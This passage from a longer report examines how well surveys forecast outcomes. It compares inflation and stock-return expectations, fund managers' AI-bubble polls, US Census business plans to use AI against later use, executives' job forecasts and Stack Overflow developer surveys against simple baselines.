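Ang and colleagues suggest that a median survey forecast pools a lot of information. One respondent follows oil prices, another follows wages, another has just heard that rents are going up, and no single model contains all of it. If pooling were the whole explanation, combining models should work too, but averages of many models rarely beat the best single one, and a model built on 65 economic series did worse than the surveys. Respondents may know things that are in none of the series, such as an announced tax change.

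Surveys may also have forecast inflation better than the models because people adjusted faster. The Federal Reserve brought inflation down in the early 1980s and then kept it fairly steady. Anyone who read a newspaper knew that something had changed, but a formula fitted to data from 1952 onwards still gave a lot of weight to the 1970s. The published version of the paper tests this explanation by fitting the models to only the most recent ten years of data. The surveys still forecast better, so faster adjustment can't fully explain their advantage either.

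The advantage also depends on the period. Only the Livingston survey goes back far enough to check the years before 1985, and from 1960 to 1985 its ratio was 1.05, slightly worse than the baseline. Its forecasts had missed the pickups in inflation of 1956–59, 1967–71, 1972–75 and 1978–81. Inflation then became steadier, which left professionals less to predict. D'Agostino and Whelan found in *Federal Reserve Information During the Great Moderation* that both the Federal Reserve and commercial forecasters lost much of their lead over naive models after 1991. In Ang and colleagues' test, the professionals' ratio was 0.78 for the whole period but 0.86 from 1995 on.

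### How quickly the average takes in news

A forecast can beat the baseline and still be slow. Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2010), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, devised a test that measures how slow. It needs two forecasts of the same thing, for example inflation over the coming year, made one quarter apart. The revision is the new average forecast minus the old one. The error is what actually happened minus the new forecast. The test is a regression of the error on the revision:

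error = constant + b × revision + surprise

If everyone used all the news immediately, b would be zero, because forecasters know their latest revision when they make the forecast, so it should not predict their error. A positive b means that after the average forecast rises, the outcome tends to be higher than the new average.

The slope b implies how quickly forecasters take in news. Suppose that each quarter a share s of forecasters take in all the latest news and the rest repeat their old forecast. The new average is then s × (full-news forecast) + (1 − s) × (old average). The full-news forecast minus the new average therefore equals (1 − s)/s times the revision, so b = (1 − s)/s and s = 1/(1 + b).

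For professional forecasts of US inflation from 1969 to 2010, Coibion and Gorodnichenko estimated b at about 1.2, which gives s = 0.45. The average forecaster takes in a bit under half of the news each quarter and updates every six to seven months.

Suppose all forecasters expect 2 percent inflation, and news arrives that justifies 3 percent. If nothing else happens, the average moves like this:

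| Quarters after the news | Average forecast | Still to go |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (before anyone reacts) | 2.00% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 2.45% | 0.55 |
| 2 | 2.70% | 0.30 |
| 3 | 2.83% | 0.17 |
| 4 | 2.91% | 0.09 |

In the first quarter the revision is 0.45 and the remaining gap is 0.55. The ratio of the gap to the revision is about 1.2, the slope in the regression. Someone who knew the slope could have multiplied the first revision by 1.2, added the result to the average forecast, and reached 3 percent at once. In practice the gain is small. Crowe estimated in 2010 that this kind of correction would have cut the mean squared error of consensus forecasts by about 5 percent between 2007 and 2009. The slope is also uncertain, with a standard error of 0.5, so the share of news absorbed each quarter could plausibly be from about 30 to 80 percent.

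The same equation also holds if everyone updates constantly but sees the economy imperfectly, and so sensibly gives each new figure only part of the weight. Coibion and Gorodnichenko think this explanation fits professional forecasters better, because forecasts of different variables adjust at different speeds, which a single rate of updating can't explain. They also found that forecasters adjust faster when the news is hard to miss. The average forecast adjusted faster after a few quarters of recession, and with little delay after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Adjustment sped up through the 1970s, was fastest around 1983–84, and then slowed as the economy became more stable.

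In both versions each forecaster is rational, and only the average is slow to reflect news. But Fuhrer, in a later study of individual answers, found that households and professionals each underreact to news on their own, including in the Michigan survey and a European survey of professionals. Bordalo and colleagues ran a similar test on individual professionals in 2020 and mostly found overreaction, so how individuals react is unsettled. The dispute doesn't matter to a forecaster who uses only the average. The test works for any group that repeatedly forecasts the same thing, including people who give dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

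### The surge of 2021 and the forecasts since

By 2021 American inflation had been low for so long that people could be expected to adjust their forecasts slowly when it rose. In February the median household in the Michigan survey expected prices to rise 3.3 percent over the next year, and professional forecasters expected a little over 2 percent, but prices rose 7.9 percent. The professionals then raised their forecasts quarter after quarter and were still too low, which is the pattern the revision test detects.

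| Forecast made in | Households' forecast | No change | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | 3.3% | 1.7% | 7.9% |
| June 2021 | 4.2% | 5.4% | 9.1% |
| June 2022 | 5.3% | 9.1% | 3.0% |

So households twice underestimated inflation by more than 4 points during the surge. Assuming that inflation would stay where it was did worse than the survey in the first row, better in the second and far worse in the third. In June 2022, with inflation at a forty-year high, the median household expected it to fall a long way within a year, and it fell even further. As in the 1970s, the survey gave little warning that inflation was about to take off. It was much more useful for judging whether high inflation would last.

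Households' inflation forecasts have been less accurate since then. In May 2025, after President Trump announced large tariffs, their median forecast reached 6.6 percent, the highest since 1981, but inflation has stayed well below that. Professionals, who expected roughly 3 to 3.5 percent, were much closer. The household figure was partly due to politics. Democrats expected prices to rise sharply and Republicans expected them to hardly rise, a partisan split much like the one in the sentiment index.

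By October 2025 the median household forecast of inflation over the next year had come down to 4.6 percent. Inflation was then about 3 percent, and professionals expected it to stay there or fall slightly. Prices rose 3.8 percent in the year to October 2026, so households were 0.8 points too high and a forecast of no change was too low by about the same amount. Households probably deserve little credit for doing no worse than that forecast, because the jump in petrol prices in spring 2026 raised inflation towards a household forecast that had been too high for most of the previous year.

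### Expected returns on shares

Surveys of expected share returns have no comparable successes. Greenwood and Shleifer (2014), in *Expectations of Returns and Expected Returns*, collected six sources covering 1963 to 2011, including Gallup's polls of investors, a survey of companies' chief financial officers, a poll of members of an association of individual investors, and an index of what investment newsletters recommend. The six move closely together, which they would not do if the answers were mostly noise or depended on the wording. People expect high returns when prices have recently risen and when the market is already high.

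Finance theory gives reasons to expect the reverse. If a share costs $100, pays a $4 dividend that grows 3 percent a year, and rises in price in line with the dividend, its owner earns 4 + 3 = 7 percent a year. If the price then jumps to $160 with no change in the dividend or its growth, a new buyer gets a dividend yield of only 2.5 percent and a return of 5.5 percent. Existing owners have just made 60 percent and, going by the surveys, now expect more.

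Greenwood and Shleifer compared the survey answers with expected returns calculated from measures like this one, which economists have used to predict returns over several years. The two were strongly negatively correlated. The relation between the survey answers and later returns was also mostly negative, but much less precise, because returns measured over several years overlap and even half a century contains few independent cases.

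Respondents who said they expected high returns seem to have meant returns rather than company performance. Companies can do well while their shares return little, if the price already reflects that performance. But the question was about returns, and the respondents included chief financial officers, who know the difference. Investors also put more money into share funds when they expected higher returns from shares.

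A reliably wrong survey would still be useful if it added information beyond prices, because a forecaster could predict the opposite. But if optimism is high mainly because prices are high, a forecaster can get most of the same information from prices, which are available every minute. Agreement among the six surveys doesn't make them more useful, because they share the same error.

### Fund managers and the AI bubble

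Bank of America polls managers of large funds every month about their worries and holdings. In October 2025, a record 54 percent said AI stocks were in a bubble, and 38 percent said they were not.

The Nasdaq Composite, a US share index dominated by technology companies, stood at about 22,500 when that poll came out. It rose for most of a year to a record of roughly 27,600 in October 2026, about 23 percent higher, and then fell fast. The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026) reports a drop of 5.5 percent on 5 November alone, to 24,315. The main index of chip makers fell further, losing a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St. The Nasdaq closed at 24,187 on 4 December after another drop, Xinhua reported.

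That is still about 7 percent above the index's level when a majority of managers saw a bubble. Someone who sold because of their answer would have missed a rise of 23 percent and, even after the fall, a small gain. The managers could yet be right, since another fall of 7 percent would bring the index back to that level. But their warning would still have come more than a year too early to be much use for timing.

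The managers increased their own technology holdings despite their worries. *美银调查拉响“拥挤警报* (2026), on the Chinese financial site JRJ, reports that 161 managers with $453 billion between them answered the poll of 2 to 8 October 2026. About 45 percent expected an AI bubble in 2027 and 42 percent did not. The balance score for holding more technology than the benchmark index rose from 30 to 37 percent, its highest since August 2020, in the same month that the market peaked.

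Fund managers cut back on tech after prices had fallen. By the November poll the net share overweight in tech was down to 12 percent, the largest cut since June 2006, as *Fund Managers Cut Their Tech Overweight by the Most Since 2006* (2026) reports. This is the pattern Greenwood and Shleifer described, here among professional investors. The share of managers calling a bubble the biggest risk to the world economy also rose, from 23 percent in October to 34 percent in November, according to Kommersant's *Bank of America* (2026). Some of that rise may not be about AI. Managers can name only one biggest risk, and the share naming a disorderly rise in bond yields had dropped from over 30 percent to 13 percent, so many managers had to choose a different answer.

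Some of the bank's other measures showed warning signs before the fall. In July, a record 80 percent of managers named chip shares as the most crowded trade in the market. In August, two months before the peak, the bank's own indicator, which treats extreme optimism as a reason to sell, reached 9.3 out of 10 and gave a sell signal. Readings from other times make these warnings less impressive. Managers had already been naming chip shares as the most crowded trade for months, and they did so again in November, after the fall. The last time technology holdings were this high, in August 2020, the Nasdaq was about 30 percent higher a year later.

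One rise and one fall can rule out a simple claim, such as that shares fall soon after most managers call them a bubble. They can't show whether the polls help with forecasting, because fourteen monthly polls about the same boom are closer to one observation than to fourteen. It is also hard to say what would have proved the managers wrong, because "bubble" has no agreed size or date. One answer in the November poll will be easy to check. Fifty-two percent of managers expected at least one of the giant cloud companies building AI data centres to announce a cut in investment within six months, by about May 2027.

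### Why the records differ

A share price is already a forecast by people with money at stake. If most large investors believe AI shares are too expensive and act on it, they sell and the price falls the same day, so their belief no longer helps a forecaster. What remains in the survey is either a belief they didn't trust enough to trade on or a reaction to past prices. Consumer prices adjust more slowly to expectations. A shopkeeper who expects costs to rise 4 percent will mostly wait until they do before raising prices, so the expectation stays useful for a while.

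Expectations of inflation and of stock returns also affect outcomes differently. Workers who expect inflation ask for higher wages and firms that expect it raise their prices, which pushes inflation towards the forecast. Investors who expect high returns buy shares, which raises the price today and lowers the return for later buyers.

Surveys sometimes forecast better than market prices do. Models built on bond yields predicted inflation less accurately than a telephone survey of a few hundred households. Yields depend on many things besides expected inflation, whereas an interviewer can ask about expected inflation directly.

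No market price already reflects managers' private plans to use AI, so in that respect forecasts of AI adoption are more like forecasts of inflation than of stock returns, and it's reasonable to hope that they're informative. But the inflation surveys did best when inflation was fairly stable, from 1986 to 2002, when its standard deviation was 1.1 percentage points, compared with 2.9 over the half-century from 1952. When inflation was volatile, the economists in the Livingston survey did no better than a formula. AI use and AI capability have been climbing quickly, so people forecasting them are probably in a position more like that of an inflation forecaster in 1973 or 2021 than in 1995.

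## Business plans to use AI and what businesses then did

Since September 2023, the US Census Bureau has asked businesses whether they use AI and whether they expect to be using it in the next six months. Comparing the share that expects to use AI with the share that reports using it six months later gives a more direct test of expectations than any other survey about AI allows.

### Who answers and what the Bureau asks

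The questions belong to the Business Trends and Outlook Survey. According to *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2024), the Census Bureau draws a sample of about 1.2 million nonfarm employers each year and splits it into six panels of about 200,000. It surveys one panel every two weeks, so each firm is contacted every twelve weeks. About 16 percent responded in the early months. By late 2025 each survey received about 20,000 responses, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* by the Federal Reserve economist Allen (2026).

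The Bureau weights the answers to represent all employers, so the headline figure is a share of firms. A bakery with three staff counts as much as a bank, and about 57 percent of American firms have fewer than five employees. Surveys of workers give much higher figures.

Respondents report whether the business used AI in the last two weeks and whether they think it will be using AI during the next six months. They can answer yes, no or "do not know". The two periods differ in length, so a firm that tries AI in March and drops it in April can truthfully say in January that it expects to use AI and in June that it hasn't used it in the last two weeks. Expected use should therefore be a little higher than later use even if nobody makes a mistake.

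In the first winter, about 23 percent of firms did not know whether they would be using AI in the next six months. When the Bureau tested the questions beforehand, some respondents worked in accounting and knew little about their company's technical plans. Firms that did not know whether they were already using AI averaged 49 employees, compared with 19 for firms that said they were not.

The Census Bureau has changed the wording of its question twice. Until November 2025 it asked about AI used "in producing goods or services". It then asked about use in any business function, which also covers a firm that only drafts emails with a chatbot. Reported use rose from about 10 percent in September to 17.3 percent in November, almost entirely because of the new question. In October 2026 the Bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" to comply with an executive order, with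 the old name in brackets (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). Since then, 13.9 percent of businesses have said they don't know whether they use it, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026). That is up from 10 or 11 percent at the end of 2025, but nobody has shown that the new name caused the rise.

A firm's reported plan to use AI can't be fairly compared with its later use if the survey's wording changed in between. That leaves two periods in which plans and outcomes are comparable, one of about two years and one of about eleven months.

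### Plans against two baselines

The table compares the share of firms that expected to use AI with the share using it about six months later. "No change" is a forecast that use stays where it was when firms stated their plans, and "Trend" is a forecast that it keeps rising at its recent pace. Errors are in brackets, in percentage points, and are negative when the forecast was too low.

| Plans made | Outcome in | Actual use (%) | Plans | No change | Trend |
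|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | late February 2024 | 5.4 | 6.3 (+0.9) | 3.7 (−1.7) | no earlier data |
| February 2024 | September 2024 | 5.7 | 6.6 (+0.9) | 5.4 (−0.3) | 7.1 (+1.4) |
| Start of 2025 | end of June 2025 | about 9 | about 9 (0) | 6 to 7 (−2 to −3) | unclear |
| November 2025 to January 2026 | May to July 2026 | 21.1 | 22 (+0.9) | 17.9 (−3.2) | 21.9 (+0.8) |
| Early April 2026 | early October 2026 | 24.6 | 23 at most (−1.6 or worse) | 19.8 (−4.8) | 22.1 (−2.5) |

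The first three rows use the old wording, and the last two use the "any business function" wording. The figures for 2023 and February 2024 come from Bonney and colleagues. Allen reports that use rose by 3.9 points, or 68 percent, in the year to September 2025, which implies that about 5.7 percent of firms used AI in September 2024. Allen also reports that about 9 percent of firms planned to use AI at the start of 2025, and that use had reached that level by the end of June.

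For 2026, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, puts expected use at 22 percent. Actual use comes from Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultancy's compilation of Census Bureau figures. The trend in the last two rows is a straight line fitted to every survey available with that wording and extended by 26 weeks. The trend in the second row repeats the previous rise. Expected use in April 2026 is known only roughly. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* puts it between 20 and 23 percent from December to early May.

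Firms' plans predicted later AI use more accurately than a forecast of no change in four cases out of five. This is an easy test to pass, because more firms always expect to use AI than currently use it. Plans therefore always imply growth, and when use is growing, a forecast of growth will usually beat a forecast of no change. The exception was in 2024, when use barely changed for half a year and most of the increase firms expected did not happen.

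The recent trend is harder to beat. Businesses' plans were half a percentage point closer than the trend in 2024 and no closer in the winter of 2025–26. In April 2026 they may have done better or worse, depending on where in the Bureau's range they fell. Differences of this size are close to the noise in the survey. Reported use fell from 18.9 percent to 17.5 percent between two surveys in early 2026 and was back at 18.9 percent a month later, and it's unlikely that one firm in seventy gave up AI for a few weeks. Five comparisons are far too few for the out-of-sample regressions that economists run on consumer sentiment. The plans were decent forecasts, but nobody can yet tell whether they add any information beyond the recent trend.

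Plans were least accurate among the largest firms. In the first winter, 7.2 percent of firms with at least 250 employees used AI and 11.0 percent expected to. The straight lines fitted in the Census Bureau's *Is AI Use Increasing Among Small Businesses?* (2024) put use at about 7.8 percent by August 2024. The large firms' plans were more than 3 points too high, while a forecast of no change would have been about half a point too low. Among firms with one to four employees, 7.0 percent expected to use AI and about 5.8 percent did. Large firms have more people who can announce an AI project, and perhaps more steps between announcing it and using AI.

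In the summer of 2026 the error changed direction, as use grew faster than either firms' spring plans or the trend had predicted. Use rose by 3.3 points in the seven months from mid-November to mid-June, then by 4.0 points in the next sixteen weeks. The two surveys published since the change to "Super Intelligence" put use at 24.2 and 25.0 percent, which suggests that the new name had little effect on the share of "yes" answers, though continued growth could have offset a small drop.

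### Did plans turn up first?

Extrapolating a trend cannot predict a change of pace, so if firms' plans predicted one even once, that would be good evidence that they contain information the trend lacks. Goldschlag, who co-wrote the Census study and now writes for the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, argues that they did. In his reading, the share of firms expecting to use AI began to climb in August 2024 while actual use stayed on its old path. Actual use then sped up at the beginning of 2025, about when the plans implied it would.

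Poleg, in *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed*, fitted two joined straight lines to the same series for actual use under the original wording, and used a program to find the best-fitting date for the bend, which was 25 August 2024. Use was rising by 1.2 points a year before then and by 4.4 afterwards. If that is right, the trends in plans and use changed in the same month, and plans gave no advance warning of the change in use.

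The yearly figures fit both accounts. Use rose from about 5.7 percent in September 2024 to 9.6 percent a year later, which is consistent with a bend in August or with a bend in January followed by a slightly steeper climb. The accounts differ over how many firms were using AI in January 2025, roughly 7 percent for Poleg and 6 percent for Goldschlag, but one point is a small gap in a survey this noisy. Poleg and Goldschlag also both picked their dates after seeing the outcome. Poleg calls the result exploratory and warns that ordinary significance tests don't apply to a break found by searching for one.

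The measure of expected use also counts firms that already use AI. In the Census study, 52% of the firms that expected to use AI were already using it, so expected use rises when actual use does, and an upturn in expected use is only partly a forecast. A cleaner test would be whether, among firms that don't use AI, the share planning to start rose before the share starting did, but the headline figures don't show this.

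Nobody seems to have acted on the signal at the time. Using data up to August 2024, Census staff extended their linear trends and estimated that the largest firms would take another six years to reach 25 percent AI use and the smallest about fifteen. The trend for the largest firms implied about 11 percent in September 2025, close to the 12 percent or so shown in Willison's chart of the Bureau's data. The rest of the projection can no longer be checked because the survey question now counts far more kinds of use. Under the new question, large firms were at about 30 percent by February 2026.

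### Are businesses getting better at this?

The fullest study of the survey is *AI Expectations and Outcomes* (July 2026), by Highfill and Samuels, economists at the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles America's national accounts. It compares expected with actual AI use across industries from 2023 to 2026 and describes a learning curve. Firms at first adopted AI more slowly than they had expected, then briefly faster, and more recently at close to the rate they had expected. On average, the forecasts were within 2 percentage points of actual use, according to the BEA's summary, *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use*.

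Whether a 2-point miss is small depends on how much AI use was changing. In the survey's first year, national use rose by about 2 points in total, so a miss of that size was about as large as the whole change. In 2026, when use rose by 3 to 5 points every six months, a 2-point miss still left firms' forecasts broadly right.

TechInformed, a trade publication, reports some of the paper's figures. In the last quarter of 2025, just over 20 percent of firms expected to use AI within six months, and just over 21 percent were using it in the second quarter of 2026. Firms' expectations were slightly too low in the paper and slightly too high in the table above, which covers nearly the same months, but both errors are about a percentage point. The early figures are harder to reconcile. TechInformed reports that in the third quarter of 2023, firms expected the share using AI to grow by over a quarter,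 and it grew by 14 percent. The national rates for that September, 3.7 percent using AI and 6.3 percent expecting to, imply an expected rise of 70 percent. The paper must have calculated its shares differently, but in both sets of figures firms expected more growth than occurred.

Highfill and Samuels say that the results are consistent with businesses learning to judge where AI is useful to them, but that a longer series is needed to be sure. The forecasts came closest just as the Bureau broadened the question, which may also explain the improvement. Respondents, especially those in the accounts department, can foresee whether anyone in the firm will use AI for anything much more easily than whether the firm will use it to produce its goods. Any learning also didn't carry over into the autumn of 2026, when AI use exceeded what businesses had planned that spring.

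Forecast accuracy also varied a lot between industries. Finance and professional services, two of the heaviest users of AI, underestimated how much their AI use would grow between late 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. By Goldschlag's figures, both expected in November 2025 to add about 3 percentage points in six months, while education, wholesale trade and manufacturing expected to add 5 or 6. Goldschlag puts the standard error of a sector's figure at 1 to 3 points, so some of the variation is probably sampling error.

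### From motives to results

Highfill and Samuels also examined whether firms that adopted AI early achieved the goals they adopted it for. The Census Bureau's 2019 Annual Business Survey had asked firms that used AI between 2016 and 2018 why they did so. The most common reasons were to improve the quality or reliability of a process, to upgrade an outdated one, to automate tasks that employees did, and to expand the range of goods or services.

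The economists compared how common each motive was in an industry with later changes in that industry's production. Their production data split output growth into the part that comes from using more labour, capital, or bought-in materials and services, and the part that extra inputs don't explain. The second part is called total factor productivity growth.

The clearest link was that industries where many adopters wanted to expand their range had relatively faster growth in both total factor productivity and output per worker. Industries where firms had said they wanted to automate tasks, the motive that worries people most, showed no statistically significant relative decline in labour's contribution to growth. Those industries did use more capital and bought fewer outside services, which could mean that software replaced contractors before staff, but the data can't show whether it did.

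The test is weak, and it is not surprising that it found little. Only about 3 percent of firms used AI in 2018, so an industry's figures mostly reflect firms that did not use AI and therefore had no motive for using it. *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, an earlier paper by the same economists (Highfill and Samuels, 2026), shows how fragile such results can be. Its main model linked heavy use of AI to higher productivity. When the economists changed the assumed date at which AI became widespread, the results were less robust, and AI now appeared to save labour.

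### Canada and Britain

Two other governments have asked firms about their plans and later use of AI, though less often or with less closely matched questions. Statistics Canada asked firms in the third quarter of 2024 whether they planned to use AI over the following twelve months, and 10.6 percent said yes. In the second quarter of 2025, 12.2 percent said they had used it in the previous twelve months to produce goods or deliver services, double the 6.1 percent of a year earlier. Canadian firms as a group therefore slightly underestimated their use of AI, while a forecast of no change would have been half the actual figure. *Half of Canadian businesses aren't buying the AI story* (Friesen, 2026) reports that planned use had more than doubled from its 2024 level by the latest round of the survey, and that 52.7 percent of firms still had no plans to use AI.

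British firms, by contrast, overestimated how quickly they would adopt AI. In a survey of management practices by the Office for National Statistics, 9 percent of firms were using AI in 2023, and firms' expectations implied 22 percent in 2024. The Office's more frequent business survey did not show use at about that level until autumn 2025. The two surveys have different samples and questions, so the delay of about a year is only a rough estimate.

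### When intentions predict behaviour

Economists and market researchers studied stated plans before anyone asked about AI. The economist Thomas Juster thought that spending plans in surveys such as Michigan's predicted purchases poorly partly because of how the question was asked. Someone with a 40 percent chance of buying a car will truthfully say they don't intend to, and there are many such people, so households with no plan to buy make a large share of all purchases. In the 1960s Juster tested an eleven-point scale on which people rated their chance of buying, from practically none to practically certain. The ratings explained considerably more of the variation between households in later car purchases than yes-or-no answers did.

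In 1990 Charles Manski worked out how much a yes-or-no answer can tell a forecaster at best. Assume that every firm knows its true chance of using AI in six months' time, has no bias, and says yes if that chance is above one half. Of the firms that say yes, then, at least half will use AI and possibly all of them will. Of the firms that say no, at most half will use it and possibly none. If a share Y says yes, the share that ends up using AI must lie between these limits:

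lowest: Y × ½

highest: Y + (1 − Y) × ½

The lower and upper bounds are always 50 percentage points apart, whatever share of firms says yes. In the winter of 2025–26, 22 percent said yes, so the share that went on to use AI could have been anywhere from 11 to 61 percent, even if every firm was honest and well informed. The true range is wider still, because this calculation counts "do not know" answers as no.

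Actual use was 21 percent, far closer to 22 than Manski's argument guarantees. The likely reason is that most firms were not near a fifty-fifty chance of using AI. In the Census study, 80 percent of firms that weren't using AI expected not to start, and 68 percent of those using it expected to continue. If a plumber's chance of using AI is 2 percent and a software company's is 99 percent, yes-or-no answers lose almost no information. They lose more when many firms' chances are not so close to 0 or 100 percent. Suppose 60 percent of all firms have a 10 percent chance of starting within six months. They all answer no, because each probably won't start, but 6 percent of all firms start anyway. Something like this may explain why plans understated use in the autumn of 2026, when AI had become good enough that a firm could start using it without having planned to.

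Manski's limits also assume that firms' surprises are independent, but a new product that suits thousands of small firms would raise AI use above plan at all of them at once.

*When Do Purchase Intentions Predict Sales?* (Morwitz, Steckel and Gupta, 2007) compared purchase intentions with later sales across many studies. Intentions predicted sales better over short periods than long ones, for existing products than new ones, and when people were asked about a particular brand or model than about a whole category. They were also better at predicting whether people would try a product than at predicting its total sales.

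The Census question does well on two of these counts, because it looks only six months ahead and because asking whether a firm uses AI at all resembles asking about a trial. It does badly on the others, because AI is a new and broad category whose meaning has changed while firms were being asked about it. The result on trials suggests that the survey may be a poor guide to how much AI firms will buy, since a firm whose owner drafts one letter a week with a chatbot counts the same as a firm that has rebuilt its call centre around AI.

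### What executives expect in three years

Forecasts of what AI will do to jobs fail most of these tests. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. According to NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*, the central banks and universities that ran the study asked chief executives, chief financial officers and senior finance managers the same questions between November 2025 and January 2026. Nine in ten executives said that AI had had no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. Over the next three years, they expected AI on average to raise productivity by 1.4 percent and output by 0.8 percent, and to cut employment by 0.7 percent.

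The executives' answers are roughly consistent with one another. A 0.8 percent rise in output and a 0.7 percent fall in employment imply a rise of about 1.5 percent in output per worker, close to the 1.4 percent they gave. But employees expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5 percent over the same period.

Executives decide how many people to hire, so their figure partly reflects what they intend to do, while employees can only guess. That would normally be a reason to prefer the executives' figure, but Allen notes that executives may also feel pressure to present AI as a way to save money. Three years is also a long time to plan for a technology whose uses changed noticeably within 2026, especially since the executives expected the next three years to differ from the last three, when AI had almost no effect.

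The Census Bureau has twice asked firms about effects AI has already had, and *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026) compares the answers. In the winter of 2023–24, 2.8 percent of firms said AI had increased their total employment over the past six months, and 2.6 percent said it had reduced it. Two years later, 2.3 percent reported an increase, 2.0 percent reported a decrease, and 95.7 percent reported no change. The results are much the same when firms are weighted by their number of employees. The balance score was very slightly positive both times, so the job cuts that executives foresaw had not begun to show by early 2026.

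About a tenth of the firms using AI said AI had performed a task that an employee used to do. Among those firms, the share saying AI had taken over a large number of tasks rose from 2.4 to 7.1 percent, and the share saying it had taken over a moderate number rose from 13 to 22 percent. An executive who sees this in their own firm could reasonably expect job cuts that don't yet show in the total.

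Finance chiefs have a mixed record on the forecasts that researchers have been able to check. The American part of the executive survey, the Atlanta Fed's Survey of Business Uncertainty, also asks executives to forecast their firm's growth over the next year and to give probabilities for different outcomes. Altig and colleagues reported in 2022 that these forecasts were highly predictive of actual growth, and that executives who said they were less certain made larger errors. Finance chiefs did badly at forecasting the stock market. Ben-David, Graham and Harvey asked them for a range that had an 80 percent chance of containing the market's return over the next year, and the return fell inside that range 36 percent of the time.

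Finance chiefs are good at one-year forecasts about their own firms, but forecasting AI's effect on jobs there is harder, because it means looking three years ahead and estimating something no company's accounts record. A firm knows how many people it employs but not how many it would have employed without AI. When the three years end, around the close of 2028, the only direct check on the forecast 0.7 percent cut will be to ask executives what they think AI did, and a cut of that size is far too small to detect in national employment figures.

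## Software developers' opinions of AI tools

Software developers should be better placed than chief financial officers to predict AI progress. They adopted AI tools early, and many now use them for hours a day, so they notice improvements and failures before most people do. In 2023, 44 percent of developers in the best-known survey of the profession already used AI in their work, while fewer than 4 percent of American firms used it to produce goods or services.

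### Four years of answers

Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, has covered AI in its developer survey every year since 2023. The figures below are from its *Hype or not?* (2023), *2024 Developer Survey* (2024), *Developer Survey 2025* (2025) and *Developer Survey 2026* (2026). The share using AI in 2026 is from *What the 2026 Developer Survey Reveals About AI Adoption and Trust* (2026), an article on the same survey by the training company Ardan Labs.

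| Year | Use AI tools | Plan to soon | Favourable opinion | Trust the accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 44% | 26% | 77% | 42% |
| 2024 | 62% | 14% | 72% | 43% |
| 2025 | 79% | 5% | 60% | 33% |
| 2026 | 83% | not an option | 62% | new question |

Opinion and use seem to have moved in opposite directions. From 2023 to 2025 the share using AI rose by 35 points while the favourable share fell by 17. If opinion led use, developers should have begun to drop the tools after 2025, but they used them more. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 73 percent of those who use coding assistants or agents now use them daily. (Agents are AI programs that carry out a task in several steps with little supervision.)

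Individual developers who use AI tools more also tend to like them more. In 2026, 71 percent of daily users had a favourable opinion, compared with 62 percent of all respondents. In a smaller poll the same year, Stack Overflow (2026) found that 47 percent of weekly users, but only 38 percent of daily users, named lack of trust in the results as a barrier to learning with AI. People may use a tool more because they like it, or come to like it by using it. A survey can't show which unless it follows the same people from year to year.

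### Who answered which question

Anyone can take the survey. Stack Overflow promotes it mainly through its own website, blog and email list, so frequent users of the site are more likely to see it, according to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026). AI has probably made this bias worse. In 2026, 64 percent of respondents said they visited the site less for simple questions, and a developer who now takes every question to a chatbot is unlikely to come across the survey. The number of people who answered the question on AI use fell from about 61,000 in 2024 to 34,000 in 2025.

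A change in who answered the question undermines the most quoted result, the drop in favourable opinion from 72 to 60 percent. In 2024, 60,907 people told Stack Overflow whether they used AI, but only 45,873 gave an opinion of it. That is almost exactly the number who used AI or planned to, so the survey apparently asked only them for an opinion. In 2025 nearly everyone answered the opinion question, including the 16 percent who had no plans to use AI.

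The two years look quite different when measured on the same basis. In 2024, 54 percent of all respondents viewed AI favourably and 25 percent gave no opinion. If about a fifth of that 25 percent had liked AI and two thirds had disliked it, the 2024 results for all respondents would have matched the 2025 results almost exactly without anyone changing their mind. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) describes a cooling trend, and there may have been one, but the published figures don't show it.

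The comparison of trust between 2024 and 2025 has the same flaw. Only people who used AI seem to have answered the question about trust in 2024, while almost all respondents answered it in 2025. If about 70 percent of the people left out in 2024 distrusted AI, the change in who answered would be enough to explain the rise in distrust from 30 to 46 percent.

The small recovery in 2026 is doubtful too. Only 0.5 percent of respondents chose "Not sure / I do not use AI tools" on the new trust question, although 17 percent don't use them, so most non-users probably didn't answer that part of the survey. If they also skipped the opinion question, the 62 percent who were favourable in 2026 should be compared only with the 2025 respondents who used AI tools or planned to. Roughly 67 to 71 percent of that group were favourable, so opinion would have fallen in 2026.

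Stack Overflow completely rewrote its trust question and says that 87 percent of respondents now have some level of trust in AI's output, a huge increase on the year before. The largest group, 48 percent, chose "I trust it when I can easily verify the output". Many people who said in 2025 that they distrusted AI's accuracy could have chosen that answer without changing their minds.

### Did plans predict use?

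Respondents' plans are easier to test than their opinions. Adding the share who planned to use AI soon to the share already using it gives a forecast of usage in the next survey. As with firms' plans, the baselines are no change and a continued trend, which here means repeating the last yearly rise. Errors are in brackets, in percentage points.

| Outcome | Actual use (%) | Users plus planners | No change | Trend |
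|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI tools, 2024 | 62 | 70 (+8) | 44 (−18) | no earlier data |
| AI tools, 2025 | 79 | 76 (−3) | 62 (−17) | 80 (+1) |
| AI tools, 2026 | 83 | 84 (+1) | 79 (−4) | 95 (+12) |
| AI agents, April 2026 | 59 | 48 (−11) | 31 (−28) | no earlier data |

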